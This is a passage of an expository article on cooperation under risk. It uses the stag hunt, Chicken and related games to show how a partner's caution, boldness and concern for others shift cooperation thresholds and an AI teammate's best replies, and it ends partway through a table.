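# Cooperating with Cautious and Greedy Partners: Risk, Reward and How an AI Teammate Should Respond

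## Safe rewards, joint risks and kinds of partner

Many tasks offer a choice between a small reward that an agent can earn alone and a larger one that it can earn only with a partner. The larger reward is risky because an agent that tries for it and finds no partner there wastes its effort and may end up worse off than if it had never tried. Partners differ in how much of this risk they accept and in how much they care about anyone's reward but their own. An AI system can therefore do well with one partner, human or AI, and badly with another, even when its own skill stays the same. Most of the concepts for thinking about this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and many of the recent experiments come from machine learning.

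The standard model is the stag hunt, named after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's description of hunters deciding whether to join the others in pursuit of a stag or go after hares, which one person can catch alone. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) lists other situations with the same structure. A farmer can eat what he grows or carry it to market in the hope that someone else has come to trade. A team member can work hard, but the effort is wasted unless enough colleagues do the same. A modern example is a pair of warehouse robots. Each can move small boxes by itself or drive to the far end of the building to lift a heavy crate that takes two. A robot that waits at the crate alone loses time and blocks the aisle.

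### One game and its threshold

Suppose two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or act alone. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 5. An agent that acts alone always gets 2, and an agent that cooperates while the other acts alone gets −5. We call the agent whose decision we are considering the teammate, and the other agent the partner. Each cell below gives the teammate's reward and then the partner's.

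| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Teammate cooperates** | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| **Teammate plays safe** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected reward of 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5, and playing safe has a reward of 2. The two are equal when *p* = (2 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.7. This is the cooperation threshold, the lowest *p* at which cooperating is worth the risk.

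Against a partner who cooperates 60% of the time, cooperating yields an average reward of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, so the teammate should take the safe reward of 2. Against one who cooperates 80% of the time, cooperating yields 3 on average, so the teammate should cooperate. A partner who cooperates more than half the time may therefore still be too unreliable to join.

The threshold depends heavily on how much a lone cooperator loses. If the lone cooperator got 0 instead of −5, the threshold would drop to 0.4. Doubling the joint reward to 10 and keeping the −5 would lower it only to about 0.47. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet with a much higher threshold, 0.9. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person first.

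A best reply is an action that does best against what the other players are expected to do (van Damme, 2002, *Strategic equilibrium*). "Best" is judged by the player's own objective, so a cautious player and a bold one can have different best replies to the same partner. When every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by changing action alone. The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria that involve no randomising, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both play safe.

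A different rule ignores probabilities and has the teammate pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcomes are −5 for cooperating and 2 for playing safe, so a teammate following this rule always plays safe. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the partner is to cooperate, so a wrong estimate can't hurt it. But it would play safe even with a partner who cooperates 99 times in 100, giving up an expected 4.9 for a certain 2.

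### Which outcome to expect

Both equilibria are stable, but every player prefers joint cooperation because it gives them a higher payoff. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call such an equilibrium payoff-dominant. Their other criterion, risk dominance, selects the equilibrium that is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do.

Harsanyi and Selten measured that safety by what a player would lose by deviating alone. If both players cooperate and one switches to the safe action, that player's payoff drops from 5 to 2, a loss of 3. If both play safe and one switches to cooperating, that player's payoff drops from 2 to −5, a loss of 7. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 3² = 9 for joint cooperation and 7² = 49 for joint safety. Joint safety has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, a quicker test is to assume that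 the partner is equally likely to cooperate or play safe. Playing safe is then worth more on average (2 against 0), which means that the threshold is above one half.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance precedence over risk dominance, assuming that rational players can count on one another to act on a shared interest. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi later changed his mind. Part of the case for risk dominance comes from work by Carlsson and van Damme on players who observe the payoffs with a slight error. In the present game, suppose that the safe reward can vary and that each player observes it in this way. A player who sees a safe reward above 5 will certainly play safe, because cooperating cannot pay more, and one who sees a safe reward below −5 will certainly cooperate. A player who sees a value just inside either limit knows that the partner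 may have seen one just outside it, and so leans towards the same choice as that partner. The same reasoning then applies to values further inside each limit, until the two ranges meet at 0, where playing safe pays the same as cooperating, on average, with a partner who decides by coin toss. A safe reward of 2 is above 0, so both players play safe, even though both know almost exactly what joint cooperation would pay.

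Learning pushes in the same direction. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) consider two players who each start with a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate, choose the best reply to it, and revise it after each of the other's moves. If both beliefs start above the threshold, each act of cooperation strengthens the other player's confidence and the pair settles on cooperating. If both start below it, each safe choice confirms the other's doubts. If the starting beliefs in the present game were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, both would lie above 0.7 in 9% of cases and both below it in 49%, the same 9 and 49 as in Harsanyi and Selten's comparison. In the remaining 42%, the outcome depends on how each player learns.

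People are less predictable than either criterion implies. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data on 970 participants in eight earlier stag hunt experiments, then ran their own, in which participants faced sixteen stag hunts on a single screen and met a new partner each round. Risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. Some earlier sessions reached full cooperation even though the safe outcome was risk-dominant, and in one game in the new experiment, cooperation ended at 40% even though it was risk-dominant.

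A graded measure did better. It is the highest probability of the partner playing safe at which cooperating is still worthwhile, which equals one minus the threshold, or 0.3 in the game above. In the new experiment's game with a value of one third, 44% of participants cooperated in the first round and 10% in the fifteenth. In the game with the highest value, about 0.77, the share rose from 84% to 97%. People who saw one game at a time also cooperated more than people who saw the same game among sixteen. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024), which reports a later experiment, found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each independently affect people's choices. The payoffs alone therefore do not give a teammate a reliable value of *p*, so it has to learn something about the partner.

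### Why a partner plays safe

A safe choice looks the same from outside whatever lies behind it, and at least four different things can.

A cautious partner gives up expected reward to avoid bad outcomes. It may believe that its teammate is 80% likely to cooperate and that cooperating is worth 3 on average, yet still take a certain 2 because one time in five it would lose 5. The risk here comes from the teammate's choice rather than from bad luck, such as a crate slipping from a good grip. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) treats this kind of caution, called strategic risk aversion, as a way to make an agent robust when partners deviate from what it expects. Caution alone can decide the outcome. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tests learning agents in a stag hunt that pays 4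 for hunting the stag together, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The threshold in this game is exactly one half, so the deviation losses balance. The more cautious agents settled on hares, and the less cautious ones settled on the stag.

A partner may also play safe because it doubts its teammate, even if it doesn't dislike risk. If it puts the teammate's chance of cooperating at 60%, playing safe is the correct response to that belief, though the belief may be wrong. Doubt probably explains much of what people do in the laboratory. Dal Bó and colleagues ran some sessions in which points bought chances of winning a fixed $35 prize. This removes the usual reason to be cautious about points, since more points only improve the chance of winning the same prize. Behaviour hardly changed. However, the stakes were small, and people may well be more cautious when they have more to lose.

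A partner may also play safe because it cares little about its teammate's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an agent's objective as a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's, and the weight on the partner's reward is the agent's social weight. A selfish partner has a social weight of zero. Suppose two risk-neutral partners both expect the teammate to cooperate 60% of the time. The selfish one expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from playing safe, so it plays safe. The other gives both rewards equal weight, so it also counts the −5 that its teammate suffers when left alone at the crate. It values a mismatch at −1.5, the average of 2 and −5, whichever of the two is left alone. Cooperating then scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 and playing safe scores −0.1, so it cooperates. Its threshold is 0.35, half the selfish partner's. A selfish partner can therefore still cooperate in a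 stag hunt, but it needs to be more confident that its teammate will cooperate too.

Finally, the partner may be unable to do its part. In level-based foraging, a grid game common in this research, each agent and each item of food has a level, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's. A weak partner that walks past a high-level item may lack the ability to help collect it, rather than being cautious or selfish. Similarly, a robot's gripper may be unable to hold a crate, or a novice may not have learned how to do the joint task. Reassurance can help a partner that has doubts, and a smaller penalty for failure can help a cautious one, but neither gives a partner an ability it lacks.

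### Two meanings of "greedy"

People call a partner greedy for being bold or for being selfish, two largely unrelated traits. A bold partner accepts a worse expected reward for a chance of a high one. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) builds such agents by giving extra weight to the upper tail of the possible rewards, which makes them more willing to hunt the stag even where hunting alone brings a heavy loss. A selfish partner gives no weight to its teammate's reward. In the stag hunt, these traits can lead to opposite choices. A bold partner who thinks cooperation is at most 50% likely may still go to the crate for the reward of 5, while a selfish partner who thinks it is 60% likely stays with the small boxes.

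Research on social dilemmas, situations in which individual incentives work against the common good, uses "greed" to describe the payoffs instead of the player. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use "greed" for cases where exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, and "fear" for cases where mutual non-cooperation yields more than cooperating alone. The stag hunt involves only fear. Here, abandoning a cooperator yields 2 and joining one yields 5, so even a thoroughly selfish partner has no motive to desert a teammate it trusts to cooperate. Selfishness does more damage in tasks that allow free-riding, where a partner can leave the effort to its teammate and still share the reward.

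In reinforcement learning, "greedy policy" has a separate meaning: a rule that picks whichever action currently has the highest estimated value. Leibo and colleagues gave their agents an "epsilon-greedy" version, which acts at random with a small probability to keep exploring. A greedy policy can be cautious or bold, selfish or generous, depending on what its estimates measure.

### Learning agents and unfamiliar partners

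In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many steps rather than a single action. In a short version of their paper with the same title, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) put the stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Each plant is worth 1 point, and the stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. To cooperate, an agent has to move towards the stag and wait for the other.

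The simplest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself or with the partners it is trained alongside. This often produces private conventions. In one pair of warehouse robots, the first robot may learn to always take the left end of a crate, while another pair learns the reverse. Each pair works smoothly, but robots from different pairs may reach for the same end. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards without talking. One training run may end with "always pick green" and another with "always pick purple", so agents from the two runs fail every time they are paired.

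Researchers expose such failures through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that the gap between average self-play and cross-play scores indicates how far agents rely on conventions that strangers do not share. Researchers working on zero-shot coordination try to close this gap by finding training methods that different developers could apply separately and still produce compatible agents.

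*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines the broader problem of ad hoc teamwork as building agents that can cooperate with others without training together or fixing a communication protocol beforehand. For example, when two drivers meet on a road too narrow for both, one can pull over without any prior agreement. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which have to adapt to one another in ordinary language.

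The field's usual assumptions fit cautious partners better than selfish ones. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and teammates who behave collaboratively. A selfish partner may not meet the third. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) object that most of this work also assumes collaboration is the right choice in every episode. In their experiments, the partner may want different fruit from the learner, so the learner can fail either by pursuing a joint goal its partner does not share or by missing one they do share.

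Much recent work on unfamiliar partners leaves out selfishness by giving both players a single shared reward. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a study that ends with 73 people playing a cooking game with AI agents. The researchers saved copies of the artificial training partners at early, middle and late stages of learning, so the partners differ in habits and skill, but none can be selfish because none has a reward of its own.

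## How caution and greed change a partner's choices

In the stag hunt above, an agent that cares only about its own average reward cooperates when it thinks the other player is at least 70% likely to cooperate. Caution, boldness and concern for the other player's reward each change that threshold, and simple formulas give the size of the change. From here on, the partner is deciding, and *p* is the probability it assigns to the teammate cooperating.

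### One formula for caution and boldness

The entropic risk measure scores an uncertain reward *u* as

−(1/*t*) ln E[exp(−*t u*)]

where E is the average over the possible outcomes and *t* is the partner's attitude to risk. To apply it, we turn each possible reward into exp(−*t u*), average the results by their probabilities, and convert that average back into units of reward. When *t* is positive, exp(−*t u*) is much larger for bad outcomes than for good ones, so the bad outcomes dominate and the score falls below the expected reward. When *t* is negative, the good outcomes dominate and the score rises above it. As *t* approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary expected reward.

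*Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) compares a certain $1 with a one-in-forty chance of $40. Both are worth $1 on average. The formula gives the lottery a value of about $0.25 when *t* = 0.1 and about $8.50 when *t* = −0.1.

In the stag hunt, cooperating brings 5 with probability *p* and −5 otherwise. The cautious partner from the earlier case thinks the teammate is 80% likely to cooperate, so *p* = 0.8. With *t* = 0.2, the two outcomes become exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(1) ≈ 2.718, and their weighted average is 0.838. Cooperating is therefore worth −5 ln 0.838 ≈ 0.88 to this partner, who plays safe because the safe reward is 2.

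Setting the score of cooperating equal to 2 gives the threshold for any *t*:

*p* = (exp(5*t*) − exp(−2*t*)) / (exp(5*t*) − exp(−5*t*))

This is about 0.87 for the cautious partner with *t* = 0.2, 0.70 for a neutral partner, and about 0.48 for a bold one with *t* = −0.2. The bold partner will join a teammate who has a 50% chance of leaving it alone at the crate, even though its average payoff is then 2 lower than if it played safe.

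Pushing *t* further in either direction moves the threshold towards 1 or 0. Brice and colleagues call the limiting cases extreme pessimists and extreme optimists. An extreme pessimist follows the worst-case rule described earlier, while an extreme optimist looks only at the highest possible reward, however unlikely. Extreme optimism suits an agent that can restart the interaction as often as it likes until it wins, though it seems absurd for a single hunt.

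Even when *t* is fixed, the threshold depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling *t*, and raises the cautious partner's threshold from 0.87 to 0.96, although adding 10 to every payoff changes nothing. So the formula predicts that a cautious partner becomes harder to persuade as the stakes grow, even if the proportions between the payoffs stay the same.

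### Caution as an imagined adversary

Another way to derive the cautious partner's score is to suppose that the partner imagines an adversary who can change how often the teammate cooperates and wants to lower the partner's reward. The adversary incurs a penalty for each departure from the behaviour the partner really expects. This penalty, which the partner adds to the remaining reward, is 1/*t* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger *t* reduces the penalty for a given departure, which makes the adversary "less constrained", in the words of *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026).

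For the partner with *t* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, the adversary does the most damage by cutting the imagined rate of cooperation from 80% to 35%. This lowers the expected reward from 3 to −1.49, and the penalty adds back 2.37, for a total of 0.88, as before. Cutting the rate further would raise the penalty by more than it lowered the expected reward. The two calculations would also agree for other numbers. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, use a general theorem that every risk measure in a broad class, the convex ones, has a matching adversary and penalty.

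This reading also gives strategic risk aversion an exact meaning. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, the adversary can change only the other players' decisions. Suppose the crate slips one time in ten even when both robots lift it, and a slip gives each of them a reward of −5. A strategically risk-averse partner averages over the slips, which lowers the joint reward from 5 to 4. With *t* = 0.2, its threshold is about 0.90. A partner that is equally cautious about slips and about its teammate has a threshold of about 0.97, so it will almost never go to the crate.

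Mazumdar and colleagues allow for both kinds of caution in games that unfold over time, but they don't make players cautious about their own randomising, which could leave a game with no equilibrium. Their model, which combines risk aversion with a tendency to make mistakes, could reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. That is encouraging, but the model's parameters were allowed to vary from game to game. Most of the games were also versions of matching pennies, in which one player wins what the other loses, so the good fit is weak evidence about joint tasks.

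For a bold partner, a helper replaces the adversary. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) let an agent evaluate its team as if the members behaved better than they do, again with a KL penalty for departing from their real behaviour. In the stag hunt, a partner with *t* = −0.2 who expects cooperation half the time acts as if the rate were 88%. The average reward at that rate would be 3.81, and subtracting the penalty of 1.64 leaves 2.17, slightly more than the safe reward. The partner can know that the rate is 50% and still choose as an optimist would.

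Conditional value at risk is an alternative that *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) lists among the widely used risk measures. It averages only the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst half or tenth. In the stag hunt, a partner that averages the worst half has a threshold of 0.85, and one that averages the worst tenth has a threshold of 0.97. Averaging the best half instead produces a bold partner with a threshold of 0.35. The measure is easy to explain, but it discards information. A partner that averages the worst half gives cooperation the same score of −5 whether the teammate cooperates half the time or never.

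### Gains, losses and distorted probabilities

Neither measure distinguishes gains from losses. People care a great deal about that difference, and cumulative prospect theory tries to describe how it affects their choices. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated the theory's parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money.

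The theory begins with a reference point, the outcome that a person treats as neither a gain nor a loss. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25*x*^0.88. The exponent makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent and the factor are medians, and individual students differed.

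Suppose the partner's reference point is 0 and loss aversion is its only departure from neutrality. The −5 then counts as −11.25, and cooperating is worthwhile when 5*p* − 11.25(1 − *p*) is at least 2, which puts the threshold at about 0.82. Later work suggests slightly weaker loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, which would put the threshold at about 0.80.

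People also distort probabilities. In the theory, a gain with probability *p* receives the weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61, and losses follow the same formula with 0.69 in its place. The result is that small probabilities count for too much and moderate or large ones for too little. A 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.19, for example, and a 90% chance gets 0.71. Both errors discourage joint risks when the teammate is fairly reliable, because the likely success shrinks and the unlikely failure grows. With all of the 1992 estimates together, the stag hunt threshold rises to about 0.93. At that point the partner gives the 93% chance of success a weight of only 0.76, and the 7% chance of being left alone a weight of 0.14.

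*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car and coming to a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and also bring a fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most participants preferred to stop. The 1992 weighting function gives a 5% chance of loss a weight of 0.11, so a model that uses it can predict this mistake.

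A change in a partner's reference point can change its choice even when the payoffs stay the same. A partner that has come to expect the joint reward may treat 5 as its reference point. Playing safe then looks like a certain loss of 3, and cooperating looks like a gamble between no loss and a loss of 10. People tend to take risks to avoid a sure loss, so the threshold falls from 0.93 to about 0.67. This is a calculation from the theory rather than a finding about stag hunts, but it means a partner's past successes could affect its choices even if it learned nothing from them about the teammate.

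Loss aversion can also lead an agent to avoid partners altogether. In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) trained artificial agents whose rewards depended on their own and their neighbours' actions. Agents with stronger loss aversion were more inclined to isolate themselves.

### Concern for the teammate's reward

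Selfishness needs a different formula because it concerns whose reward the partner values, not how it handles uncertainty. Suppose a risk-neutral partner puts weight *w* on the teammate's reward and 1 − *w* on its own.

If the teammate cooperates, the partner's decision to cooperate raises its own reward from 2 to 5 and the teammate's from −5 to 5. The weighted gain is 3(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, or 3 + 7*w*. If the teammate plays safe, the decision to cooperate lowers the partner's own reward by 7 and leaves the teammate's at 2, so the weighted loss is 7(1 − *w*). Cooperating is worthwhile when *p* times the gain is at least 1 − *p* times the loss, which gives a threshold of

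7(1 − *w*) / (3 + 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*)) = 0.7(1 − *w*).

The formula reproduces the earlier thresholds of 0.7 for a selfish partner and 0.35 for one with equal weights. A partner that cares only about its teammate has a threshold of zero, because in this game its cooperation can help the teammate but never hurt it.

Selfishness therefore makes joint risk less likely and boldness makes it more likely, so a single scale from cautious to greedy would put two traits with opposite effects at the same end. The thresholds below come from applying the entropic formula to the weighted reward.

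| Attitude to risk | Selfish (*w* = 0) | Equal weights (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (*t* = 0.2) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Bold (*t* = −0.2) | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Caution makes much less difference in the right-hand column. For a selfish partner, playing safe carries no risk, because it brings 2 whatever happens. A partner that counts both rewards equally faces a risk either way, because playing safe may leave a cooperating teammate alone with −5. It can be quite cautious and still go to the crate, partly to avoid that outcome.

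The table also shows why one threshold cannot identify a partner. The cautious partner with equal weights (0.41) behaves much like the bold, selfish one (0.48), and a neutral partner with a social weight of about 0.32 has the same threshold as the bold, selfish one. Changing the task to protect a lone teammate from loss would distinguish them, because it would weaken the caring partner's reason to cooperate but make no difference to the selfish one. A threshold well above 0.7 is more informative in this game because selfishness alone cannot produce it. The partner must be cautious or must distort the payoffs or probabilities in a similar way.

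### How stable a risk attitude is

All of this would be more useful if a partner's *t* stayed the same from one task to the next, but evidence from people suggests it may not. Tversky and Kahneman found that 22 of their 25 students avoided risk when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, and sought it when a gain was unlikely or a loss likely. A student's caution about likely gains barely predicted the same student's caution about likely losses. They concluded that there is "no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking".

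Larger studies complicate that conclusion. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. People's self-descriptions shared a general factor, which was stable over six months in a smaller group and related to real activities such as smoking. But behaviour in games and lotteries hardly correlated with those self-descriptions (0.06 on average) or even with behaviour in other such tasks (0.08). When the researchers ranked participants from most to least daring, the rankings from different behavioural tasks agreed little better than random rankings would.

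Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found the same division in data on 358 measures and more than 579,000 people. They estimated a reliability of 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural measures, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Noise in the individual measures explained very little of the disagreement, so repeating the same lottery many times would probably not make the measures agree.

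There may well be a stable trait, but a few choices in a game measure it poorly, and it may be a poor guide to the next game. Two measures agreed more when they were of the same type and concerned the same area of life. An AI teammate should therefore trust a partner's earlier choices in a similar task more than the partner's choices in an unrelated gamble.

The size of the stakes also matters, and the formulas give different predictions about its effect. The entropic measure predicts more caution as payoffs grow. Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts no change, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change how the options compare. Holt and Laury, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, report that people became much more risk-averse when real cash payments grew by factors of 20 or more, which favours the entropic prediction. When the larger payments were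 hypothetical, caution did not rise significantly. Surveys about hypothetical stakes could therefore make a partner look bolder than it will be when the stakes are real.

Real money also weakens the switch from caution over gains to boldness over losses. Laury reports that with hypothetical payments, more than half of those who avoided risk for gains sought it for losses, but with cash the most common pattern was to avoid risk in both. This casts some doubt on the calculation above in which a partner who counts on the joint reward becomes bolder. However, in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) found that departures from expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, became more common as the stakes rose. They studied the Allais paradox, in which people give special weight to certainty, so going from a 99% chance to a sure thing matters more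 to them than going from 10% to 11%. The finding is therefore relevant to any task where one option is a guaranteed reward.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lotteries, questionnaires and solitary tasks, whereas the risk in a stag hunt comes from another player. The source of uncertainty can itself affect people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman note that people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions, yet they often prefer a vague bet in an area they know well to a precise bet on chance. A new teammate resembles the urn with unknown proportions, while a familiar one may be more like an area the person knows well. The same person could therefore be cautious with a new teammate and fairly bold with a familiar one, even with the same estimate of *p*.

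## The best reply when the partner's risk appetite is known

A partner's attitude to risk determines how confident it must be before it joins a risky effort. The teammate's best reply also depends on the task. When the partner is likely to hold back, the teammate should hold back too if the job takes two workers, but step in if one is enough. In the four tasks below, the teammate is risk-neutral and selfish unless stated otherwise, which separates the question of which reply benefits the teammate most from how it ought to treat its partner.

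### Both efforts are needed

In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match the partner. For example, two selfish partners might each think the teammate is 60% likely to cooperate. The bold one (*t* = −0.2) only needs that probability to be above 48%, so it goes to the crate. The cautious one (*t* = 0.2) needs it to be above 87%, so it stays with the small boxes. The teammate should join the bold partner at the crate and earn 5, but stay with the small boxes when paired with the cautious one and earn 2.

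A partner's choice depends on both its threshold and how likely it thinks the teammate is to cooperate. Even the cautious partner would go to the crate if it thought the teammate was 90% likely to come. If the teammate doesn't know what its partner expects and treats every belief between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it should put the chance of cooperation at 13% for the cautious partner and 52% for the bold one. Both are below its own threshold of 0.7, so it should play safe with either. The teammate should therefore join a moderately bold partner only if it also has reason to think the partner expects it to come.

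### One effort is enough

Suppose something is blocking an aisle and either robot can clear it. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* analyses a game with this structure. Each player receives a reward of 1 if at least one of them contributes, but contributing costs 0.4. A teammate that contributes gets 0.6 for certain. If it leaves the work to its partner, it gets 1 if the partner contributes and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is *p*, the probability that the partner contributes. It should contribute when *p* is at most 0.6.

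The best reply here is the opposite of what the partner does. The AI teammate should clear the aisle when it can't rely on its partner to do so, and leave the job to a partner who nearly always does it.

Caution makes an agent less willing to cooperate in the stag hunt but more willing to contribute in this task. With *t* = 2, the entropic score of leaving the work to the partner is −½ ln(*p* exp(−2) + 1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.6 gives *p* ≈ 0.81, so a cautious agent contributes even when its partner is 80% likely to do the job anyway. A bold agent with *t* = −2 contributes only when *p* is at most 0.36. Because the payoffs here span 1 point instead of 10, *t* = 2 represents the same caution relative to the stakes as the 0.2 used for the stag hunt.

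In both tasks, caution pushes an agent towards the action whose result depends less on the other player, which is playing safe in the stag hunt and doing the work in the blocked aisle. Economists call efforts strategic complements when one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other's less worthwhile. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey study players who lack confidence in their own probability estimates. They find that such doubt may reduce free-riding in voluntary donations to a public good, because donors who cannot count on others have more reason to give.

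Extra caution can leave both players better off on average. If two neutral players each contribute 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing. The aisle stays blocked in 16% of cases, and each player earns 0.60 on average. Two cautious players with *t* = 2 reach the same kind of balance when each contributes 81% of the time. They duplicate each other's work more often, but the aisle stays blocked in only 4% of cases, and each earns 0.64 on average. If the players took turns, each would average 0.80.

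Too much caution reverses the gain, as *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* shows with two robots that push an object towards a target. Each robot's penalty is half the square of the object's final distance from the target, plus half the square of its own push. With a target of 9, neutral robots push 3 each and leave the object well short, because each relies on the other's effort and bears the full penalty for its own. If the robots' pushes vary somewhat at random, caution about the other's push raises the average effort. A moderate amount of caution raises it to 3.6 each, which is the best they can do together. Doubling the caution raises it to 4.5 each. The object then reaches the target on average, but the penalty for effort is so large that both robots are worse off than they were without any caution.

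The same work measures free-riding as the difference between the two players' expected effort costs. It proves that, for any given difference, enough caution rules out every equilibrium with a larger one. The idea is that a free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so one that imagines an adversary interfering with the partner starts to do some of the work itself. Agents trained by trial and error show a similar pattern.

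The theorem depends on players who choose partly at random. If the partner is certain to clear the aisle, a robot that leaves the work to it is certain to earn 1. No finite amount of entropic caution lowers the score of a certain reward, because the imagined adversary can only make bad outcomes more likely if they were already possible. Less free-riding also does not always improve the team's result. The two robots earn 1.6 in total when one clears the aisle, but only 1.2 when both do. Free-riding in this game is unfair to the worker and fails badly when both robots try it, but it does not waste effort.

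### The joint action is an average

In some tasks, the outcome is a blend of both partners' choices. Suppose two robots carry a crate together, each requests a speed from 1 (slow and safe) to 9 (fast, with a high risk of dropping it), and they travel at the average of the two requests. A teammate that wants speed *s* and expects its partner to request *b* should offset that request by choosing 2*s* − *b*, or the nearest value on the scale. If it wants a speed of 4 and expects the partner to request 6, it should request 2, which brings the average to 4.

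This works only if the partner does not do the same. A partner whose ideal is 6 would want to answer the 2 with a request for 10, so it requests 9, the maximum. The teammate would then want to request −1, and settles for 1, the minimum. Neither can do better by changing its request, and they travel at 5, the same speed as if each had requested its ideal.

With other ideals, offsetting does change the result. If the teammate wants 6 and the partner wants 8, honest requests give an average of 7. If both offset, the partner's request reaches the maximum of 9, the teammate requests 3, and they travel at 6. The teammate gets its ideal speed because that ideal is nearer the middle of the scale, which leaves it more room to adjust its request. The rule therefore favors players with moderate ideals who exaggerate their requests.

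Offsetting also hides what each side wants. Against a request of 1, any partner whose ideal is 5 or more will request 9, so a mildly bold partner looks the same as a reckless one. Partners who can talk could avoid this by stating their ideals and agreeing on a speed, provided each trusts the other to keep to the agreement. It would take experiments to find out whether people and language models offset each other in such tasks.

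### The reward is contested

The fourth task is the game of Chicken. Two robots meet in an aisle that is too narrow for both, and each can press on or yield. If one presses on and the other yields, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both yield, they lose some time sorting out the passage and get 3 each. If both press on, they jam the aisle and each get 0.

The best reply to a partner who presses is to yield, which earns 1 instead of 0, and the best reply to a partner who yields is to press, which earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner yields with probability *q*, pressing earns 5*q* on average and yielding earns 1 + 2*q*, so a risk-neutral teammate should press when *q* is above one third, while a cautious one needs a higher *q*.

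The table gives the cut-off for a selfish agent in the three tasks where it chooses between two actions. In each task, caution and boldness are equally strong relative to the range of payoffs.

| Task and rule | Cautious | Neutral | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
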